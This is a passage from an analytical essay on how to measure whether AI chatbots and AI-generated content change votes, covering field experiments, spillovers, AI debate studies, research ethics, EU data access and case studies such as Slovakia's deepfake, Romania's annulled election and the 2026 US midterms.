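Those messages only encouraged people to vote, but a later trial tested eight months of persuasion. In 2020, the left-leaning organization Acronym spent $8.9 million on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states, and withheld them from a random group of voters. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared turnout among the 1,711,547 people assigned to receive the advertisements with turnout among the 287,735 in the control group.

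The advertisements changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12, so the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.34 points or more. The effect may have differed between groups. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 among people who leaned toward Trump, a difference of 0.7 points that was only just statistically significant.

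Acronym showed the average person it reached 754 advertisements, so this trial isn't open to the criticism, made of earlier field experiments, that the dose was too small to matter. The pollster Mark Mellman compared those earlier experiments to checking people's health after a single potato chip. However, Facebook could match only 60 percent of Acronym's treatment group to accounts, so many people in that group probably saw none of the advertisements.

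Aggarwal and colleagues could see who voted but not for whom. Trump supporters who stayed home may have changed their minds about him or just lost enthusiasm. The trial can't show how many people switched candidates, the change Acronym was mainly paying for.

The trial also shows how easily poor record-keeping can damage a large experiment. Acronym saved the names of people in the holdout but not the full list of people it had assigned to the advertisements. The researchers recovered a usable part of that list only because an employee happened to keep a copy, and it left out everyone over 55.

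### When people talk to each other

An experiment that randomizes individuals compares people who got a treatment with people who didn't. If treated people influence their untreated friends, both groups change, and the comparison misses the change they share.

The Facebook experiment probably missed much of the message's effect in this way, because almost everyone in the comparison group had friends who saw the message. To estimate its effect on friends, Bond and colleagues compared the close friends of people who saw the message with the close friends of people who didn't. Each close friend who saw it raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. They estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

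An indirect effect more than four times the direct one is surprisingly large, and the evidence for it is not very strong. In simulations with no real influence between friends, 95 percent of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points, and the top of that range is not far below the estimate. Ordinary Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting. The message also showed people which friends had voted, so its effect may have spread more easily than that of a private chatbot conversation would.

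Varying the share of people treated from town to town gives a more direct measure. In the invented example below, researchers randomly assign each town to have a chatbot offered to none, half or all of its voters. A conversation with the chatbot raises a person's support for a ballot measure by 4 percentage points. Talk among neighbors adds as much as 2 more points, depending on how many people in the town have used the chatbot.

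| Share of the town treated | Support among treated voters | Support among untreated voters | Support in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 55% | 51% | 53% |
| Everyone | 56% | – | 56% |

An ordinary experiment inside the half-treated towns would compare treated with untreated voters and find an effect of 55 − 51, or 4 points. The spillover is the difference between untreated voters in those towns and voters in untreated towns, which is 51 − 50, or 1 point. The full effect of giving everyone the chatbot is 56 − 50, or 6 points, which is 50% larger than the ordinary experiment's estimate.

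Spillovers can also make an effect look too large, as when an AI shopping assistant only moves sales from one brand of coffee to another. To measure the change in total sales, a company could randomly choose which cities get the assistant, then compare total coffee sales in cities with and without it, using payment or retail data from every shop. If people shop in or order from other cities, the cities would have to be far apart.

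### Rivals, and AI on both sides

A campaign's rival may not notice a chatbot that is tested on a random sample of voters. If the campaign then uses the chatbot everywhere, the rival will probably respond, which may make the effect smaller than in the test.

*Polarization by Design* (2025) uses economic theory to study how a contest between persuaders might develop as AI makes persuasion cheaper. A single powerful group prefers a closely divided public because it can then change the majority with a little persuasion. If the group has a competitor, close division is also risky, because the competitor can change the majority back just as easily. Each side therefore has a reason to push opinion to a point that is harder to reverse. In the model, competition can increase or reduce polarization, so we can't assume that two equally good persuaders will leave opinion where it started.

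A two-sided experiment could measure how much opposing chatbots offset each other's effects. Researchers would randomly assign voters to a chatbot for one side, a chatbot for the other, both, or neither. If the first chatbot alone raises support by 6 points and the second alone lowers it by 5, support should rise by 1 point among people who talk to both, provided the effects simply add. A different result would mean that hearing one argument changes the effect of the other. Detecting a departure from that sum takes twice as many people in each group as detecting an equally large difference between two groups.

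In two studies, AI persuaders argued against each other in front of people, about facts rather than votes. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 Americans and others recruited online to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions one AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, and in others two advisers argued for opposite answers.

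When a single adviser argued against a participant's first answer, the participant switched about 60 percent of the time (calculated from the published figures). With two advisers, participants switched in about 26 percent of sessions. An opposing second adviser therefore prevented many of the switches, and those that remained tended to be toward the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent with two advisers and fell from 61 to 60 percent with one.

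Carro, Mester and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with newer models and questions about unfamiliar technologies. Two opposing advisers raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser did not improve it. The study spread 507 people over five experiments, so each result comes from a fairly small group.

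These questions had correct answers, which gave one adviser an advantage. When voters disagree about values, neither side has that advantage, so their effects might cancel out more completely. Participants also had to read both sides, whereas a voter who uses only one campaign's chatbot would hear only that campaign's arguments. Two campaigns' chatbots could therefore persuade different people without countering each other's arguments.

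### When AI replaces other persuasion

Campaigns have limited money and volunteers, so a new chatbot may replace advertisements or canvassers. The gain is then only the difference between the chatbot's effect and the effect of what it replaced, such as AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. There may be no gain, since short campaign advertisements did slightly better than a chatbot on average across three issues in the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues.

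An experiment can give each arm the same budget. In some towns the campaign would spend all of it on its usual methods, and in others it would put part of it into the chatbot. The difference in results would show what the chatbot adds to a real campaign. Researchers could also record what rival campaigns spend in each town, to see whether they respond.

### An experiment a chatbot company could run

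A company with many users could combine most of these ideas without asking its chatbot to campaign for anyone. Suppose the company finds that the chatbot's answers about a state ballot measure lean toward one side. It could give a random half of its users in the state a more balanced version and keep the old version for the rest until after the election. The difference between the groups would measure the effect of the lean.

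Most users will never ask about the ballot measure. If 5 percent do, and the AI's lean shifts their votes by 2 percentage points, the average shift across all users is only 0.1 points, which would take 3.9 million people per arm to detect. Comparing only the people who ask would take about 9,800 per arm, because the effect among them is 2 points. This comparison is fair as long as researchers select people by their first question about the measure, before the two versions of the AI have given them different answers.

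The company would have to log who asked, when, and what the chatbot answered. It could then invite people in both arms to the same survey after the election, without mentioning the measure in the invitation. State records would show whether they had voted, but the researchers would have to rely on people's own reports of how they voted. The researchers would also have to check that both arms responded to the survey at similar rates.

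*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* is a precedent for combining changes to a platform with surveys. Researchers randomly changed what consenting users saw in their Facebook feeds and measured their attitudes. Participants used Facebook more than most people, so the researchers weighted their answers to match the platform's adult users. A chatbot study would need similar weights, since people who accept an invitation to a political survey probably follow politics more closely than those who decline.

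To include the effect of conversations between people, the company could vary the share of users who get the balanced version from town to town and compare official election results. This part would be much less sensitive. With 141 towns per arm and good records of past elections, it could detect a shift of 1 point across a whole town, but detecting 0.1 points would take about 14,000 towns per arm. A result near zero would therefore rule out large effects but not small ones.

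A long holdout would help detect influence that builds up slowly. The company could keep one large random group on the balanced version for several years and survey it regularly. It would have to save the full list of assignments at the start, which Acronym did not do, and publish its planned analysis before seeing the results. Outside researchers should run that analysis, because the company has an interest in finding that its chatbot has no influence.

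### A trial that can detect a shift can also cause one

An experiment has to change more votes to detect a smaller effect, and in a close election those votes could decide the result. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. To detect a half-point effect, researchers would have to give a one-sided chatbot to 157,000 Florida voters. If the effect is real, that would add about 780 votes for one side. To detect a tenth of a point, they would have to treat 3.9 million people and would add about 3,900 votes.

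Participants can consent to a risk to themselves, but an election result also affects everyone else. Researchers in two of the chatbot survey experiments reduced this problem by randomizing which side the chatbot argued for, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). They also told participants they were talking with an AI and debriefed them afterward.

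Randomizing which side the chatbot argues also makes its effect easier to detect. If one chatbot adds a point of support and the other removes one, the two groups differ by 2 points, and researchers need only a quarter as many people per arm as they would to detect a 1-point difference. But the effects cancel out only if both chatbots are equally persuasive. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, models were more persuasive when they argued the liberal side, so an evenly divided trial could still have helped liberals.

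An experiment that withholds persuasion is easier to defend ethically than one that adds it. Acronym would have shown its advertisements to everyone in the trial anyway, so the research only removed some people from the audience. Yale University's ethics board issued a waiver because an outside organization had collected the data. A company that corrects a biased chatbot for half its users can make a similar argument, though it would knowingly leave the other half with the biased version. If the company thought the bias could decide a close race, it would have to correct the chatbot for everyone and give up the experiment.

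Researchers can also avoid experimenting on live contests. Velez and colleagues chose a policy question, warned participants that they might see persuasive information, and ended the treatment in September, before the November election. This lowers the risk of affecting the election but leaves out the rival campaigns and heavy news coverage that affect real votes.

### What researchers can request in Europe

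Outside researchers can't run most of these experiments without a company's help, but the European Union gives them a way to get some of the data. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a regulator can request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. These risks include election interference. Researchers have been able to apply since October 29, 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026).

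On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), when the European Commission classed it as a very large search engine. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Researchers could now try to find out how many Europeans ask ChatGPT about an election and what it tells them. Most studies of AI persuasion lack this exposure data.

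It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the obligations apply to its search function, whose 159.1 million users account for only part of ChatGPT's total use. The rules may not cover someone who asks for voting advice without triggering a web search.

Researchers also have to show that they need the data. The Irish media regulator's page on *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says they must first consider whether public data would be enough. According to the Croatian regulator's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, companies have to provide only what is necessary and proportionate for the research. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the remaining legal, technical and organizational barriers.

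Access to a company's data doesn't let researchers randomize its users, but they could ask for the records of tests the company has already run, which might contain a usable experiment. Because those records don't show how anyone voted, researchers would still need surveys or published election results, and users' consent to link their conversations to their survey answers.

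## Can anyone tell whether AI decided a particular election?

An experiment can show that a chatbot raises support for a candidate by an average of 1 percentage point. That helps predict its effect in a similar electorate, but it doesn't show that a chatbot decided last year's election. The statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes the effects of causes, which experiments measure, from the causes of effects, which are harder to establish even with perfect data.

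In the first section's example, 50 voters talked with a chatbot and 23 voted yes, three more than would have without it. Suppose Anna is one of the 23. If the chatbot switched nobody from yes to no, the chance that it changed her vote is the backward rate, 3 in 23, or 13 percent. But the totals would be the same if it had switched all 20 people who would have voted yes to no, and 23 of the 30 who would have voted no to yes. It would then have caused every yes vote, including Anna's. Without an assumption about how many people the chatbot switched from yes to no, the chance is anywhere from 13 to 100 percent.

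Attributing an election result is easier in one way, because only the net shift in votes matters. But an average over many elections may not apply to the one in dispute. Suppose AI adds an average of 0.2 points to the winner's margin across 50 races. It might add 0.2 points in every race, or 1 point in ten races and nothing in the other 40. If a candidate won one of the 50 races by half a point, AI decided that race only if it was one of the ten.

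Several causes can also be decisive at once. If a candidate wins by 100 votes, an AI-written advertisement that added 200 votes to her lead and a storm that added 300 were each necessary for her victory. Evidence that the storm had a larger effect doesn't rule out that the advertisement changed the result.

### The margin test

Two facts are often enough to rule out a claim that AI decided an election: the winning margin and the number of people AI reached. Since a switched vote moves the margin by two:

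**share of exposed voters who must have switched = winning margin ÷ (2 × share of voters exposed)**

If the margin was 1 percentage point and AI reached 5 percent of voters, AI would have had to switch the votes of a net 1 ÷ (2 × 5), or about 10 percent, of the voters it reached to decide the election. The 2 is there because each vote switched from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes.

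| Share of voters exposed | Margin of 0.1 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 50% | Impossible |
| 5% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

These figures are net of anyone the AI pushed the other way. A 10-point effect on people's choice of president would be extraordinary, because the pro-Harris chatbot moved stated votes by only 2.1 points.

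The required share doubles if AI only got people to vote or to stay at home, because each of them moves the margin by one vote instead of the two from a switched vote. The share also depends on whom AI reached. If nine in ten of those people already supported the winner, getting 10 percent of the whole audience to switch to the winner would mean converting everyone who didn't.

It is easy to tell that fake phone calls did not decide New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024. Before the vote, up to 20,000 voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, according to Calvet-Bademunt of the think tank The Future of Free Speech. Biden won by about 55,000 votes, so the calls could not have changed the winner even if every one had cost him a vote.

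### Slovakia's fake recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with a journalist. Both quickly denied it, but a legal silence period barred the media from discussing election news. Robert Fico's party, Smer, then finished ahead of Šimečka's. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) states as fact that the fake swung the election. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that it played a key role by mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls its own analysis speculative.

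Some of the suspicion came from exit polls, which had put Šimečka ahead. In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), de Nadal and Jančárik note that Fico's supporters often distrusted pollsters and refused to answer them. Even without this problem, the exit polls would be poor evidence, because pollsters question people who have already voted. Anyone who had abandoned Šimečka over the recording would have been counted as a vote for someone else.

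According to the official results, Smer won by about 148,000 votes, or 5 percentage points. To put Smer first, the recording would have had to make about 74,000 people switch from Šimečka's party to Smer. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that tens of thousands of people heard the recording. Even if 100,000 did, about three-quarters of them would have had to switch. If the recording only brought new Smer voters to the polls, it would have had to bring about 148,000, which is more people than heard it even on that assumption.

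The size of the audience in this calculation is uncertain. De Nadal and Jančárik note that encrypted messaging apps hide how far a recording spreads, and that prominent politicians shared this one. If a million voters heard it, about a third of the total, only 7 percent of them would have had to switch. But it seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels, whose followers were unlikely to vote for Šimečka anyway.

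The answer also depends on which result is in dispute. Fico needed two partners to form a government, and the smaller one, the Slovak National Party, cleared the 5 percent threshold for seats by about 19,000 votes. Without that party, Fico and his other partner would probably have fallen short of a majority. A recording that gave the party 19,000 extra votes could have decided who governed Slovakia, even if only tens of thousands of people heard it. There is no evidence that this happened, and the recording attacked Šimečka rather than promoting the smaller party.

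De Nadal and Jančárik put more weight on older causes, including years of pro-Kremlin campaigns and public fatigue with the war in Ukraine. Before the election, only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. These conditions make Fico's victory less surprising, but they don't show that the recording had no effect, because they may also have made it more believable. Even if the recording did change votes, AI was decisive only if an actor or a skilled sound editor could not have produced an equally effective fake.

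### Romania's annulled election

On December 6, 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly led with 23 percent of the vote. The court did not base its ruling on a finding that AI had decided the election.

The court relied on declassified intelligence notes that described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. Its summary of the allegations mentioned the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. But it annulled the vote because breaches of election law had distorted voters' free choice and candidates' equal opportunity, and because the campaign had ignored financing rules. It did not estimate how many votes had changed or how many of those changes were due to AI.

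A court can annul an election because rules were broken, without determining whether AI decided the result. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that such rulings should set out the violations and the evidence precisely, and should not rest on classified intelligence alone.

The margin test can't settle Romania's case. Georgescu finished about 351,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, and the top two went through to a runoff. He would have missed the runoff if 11 percent of his 2.1 million voters had split between his two closest rivals instead, or if 17 percent had stayed at home. TikTok has millions of Romanian users, so its content could have moved that many people. But human influencers and simple automated accounts can promote a candidate without generative AI, so even proof that TikTok put Georgescu in the runoff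 would not show that AI did.

The contest for second place was far closer. Elena Lasconi beat Marcel Ciolacu by about 2,700 votes, so fewer than 1,400 people switching from one to the other could have changed who would face Georgescu. Almost anything that happened during the campaign could have had an effect that large.

### Millions of votes from a laboratory

Some claims that technology swayed an election come from multiplying an effect measured in a laboratory by a whole population. The psychologist Robert Epstein told a US Senate subcommittee in 2019 that biased Google results had probably given Hillary Clinton at least 2.6 million votes in 2016. His claim was about search rankings, but the same calculation is tempting for chatbots and AI-written content.

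Epstein's claim builds on *The search engine manipulation effect*, which he and Ronald Robertson published in 2015. In five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, they used a mock search engine whose top results favored one candidate. They concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 percent or more. Most of the American participants chose between two Australian politicians they knew little about. The effect was much smaller among Indian participants, who judged candidates in their own country's election.

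The 20 percent is an increase in the number of people who favor a candidate, not a shift of 20 percentage points. If 50 of 100 undecided voters favor her at first, a 20 percent increase brings her to 60. Suppose, using round numbers rather than Epstein's own inputs, that 130 million people vote, 10 percent of them are undecided, and half of those lean toward Clinton. A 20 percent increase in those 6.5 million means 1.3 million voters switch to her, which adds 2.6 million votes to her margin. If only half of undecided voters look up the candidates on Google, and the effect is a tenth as large outside the laboratory, the gain in her margin falls to 130,000 votes.

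Epstein also collected more than 13,000 real searches from a monitoring panel before the 2016 election and found that Google's results favored Clinton. Clinton called the work debunked and said it was based on 21 undecided voters. That number appears to refer to the undecided members of the 95-person panel. Epstein answered that he used the panel only to record what Google displayed, and that he estimated the size of the effect from experiments with thousands of people. Google denied ever altering its results to manipulate political sentiment.

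Epstein is right that the experiments had far more than 21 participants, but a larger laboratory sample can't show how real voters responded to the actual search results. A tilt toward Clinton also doesn't show what a fair ranking would have looked like, because a fair ranking may favor one candidate if the other is getting worse press. Robertson later led a 2023 study in *Nature* that found people chose to engage with more partisan news than Google's results showed them. The 2.6 million figure is therefore an estimate of how many votes might have changed if the laboratory effect had carried over to the election, not a measurement of votes that changed.

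### What reviews of the 2024 elections found

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay conclude that generative AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted. They argue that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more.

Part of their case comes from research on older forms of persuasion, including the field experiments described earlier in which campaign contact had little or no effect. They also cite an experiment by Allcott and colleagues that removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. In commercial advertising, raising spending by 1 percent typically increases sales by only about a tenth of a percent. This research gives good reason to expect small effects from AI content, but it did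 not measure AI's effect on votes in 2024.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in places such as the United Kingdom and France, according to Calvet-Bademunt. Its researchers counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign, and 11 in the French and European Parliament campaigns combined. In an earlier report, they had looked for results that differed clearly from the polls. That method could detect an upset as large as Georgescu's but not a shift of half a point, because polls often miss by 2 or 3 points. It would also miss people whose minds AI had changed before pollsters questioned them.

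Others are more cautious about 2024. Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, agree that the predicted catastrophe did not occur in the United States, but argue that there is too little data for a definitive answer, partly because campaigns disclose little about their advertisements. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against treating the 2024 outcome as a sign of stability.

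Small shifts can decide who controls the House of Representatives. In 2024, Republicans won 220 seats and Democrats won 215. Republicans won their three closest races by a combined margin of about 7,300 votes, so fewer than 4,000 people switching their votes in those districts would have given Democrats the majority. None of these reviews could have detected a shift that small. They are good evidence against large swings, but they can't rule out that AI helped decide who controlled the House. There is also no evidence that it did, and the same could be said of a local scandal or a well-run phone bank.

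### The 2026 midterms

AI was much more visible in the US midterms of November 2026. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) lists 164 AI advertisements by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the project had counted 220, with more than $137 million spent. Part of the increase during the year may reflect more searching. The project looks for news reports, AI disclaimers and visual signs of AI, so it misses advertisements in which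 nobody noticed the technology.

Spending doesn't show how many votes changed. Comparing results in places with many and few AI advertisements would be misleading, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close race. Without AI, a campaign would probably have spent much of the same money on ordinary advertisements. The added effect of AI could be large for a deepfake that shows a candidate saying something they never said, and close to zero for an AI-made picture of a flag.

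For chatbots, the margin test depends on what counts as exposure. If the 8 percent of adults who used chatbots for election information made up 8 percent of voters in a race with a 1-point margin, about 6 percent of them would have had to switch candidates to change the result. But Xinhua cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about 40 percent of respondents had received election details through an AI search summary. If 40 percent of voters had seen such summaries, a net switch of 1.25 percent of them would be enough, provided the summaries favored the same side.

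Most of these answers probably contained little persuasion, because people mainly ask chatbots for facts, but wrong facts could still keep people from voting. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate 92 to 95 percent of the time. Suppose 8 percent of voters each asked one such question, 8 percent of the answers were wrong, and every wrong answer led to a lost vote. About 0.6 percent of voters would lose their vote. Mistakes that affected both parties' supporters equally would barely change the margin, but Greene found that the models were less accurate in Spanish, so some groups may have received more wrong answers than others.

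AI can also affect voters who never see a fake. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry people will start to doubt real footage. A voter might dismiss a genuine video of a candidate taking a bribe because she has heard that such videos are easy to fake. The margin test helps little here because nobody can count the people who have become more doubtful.
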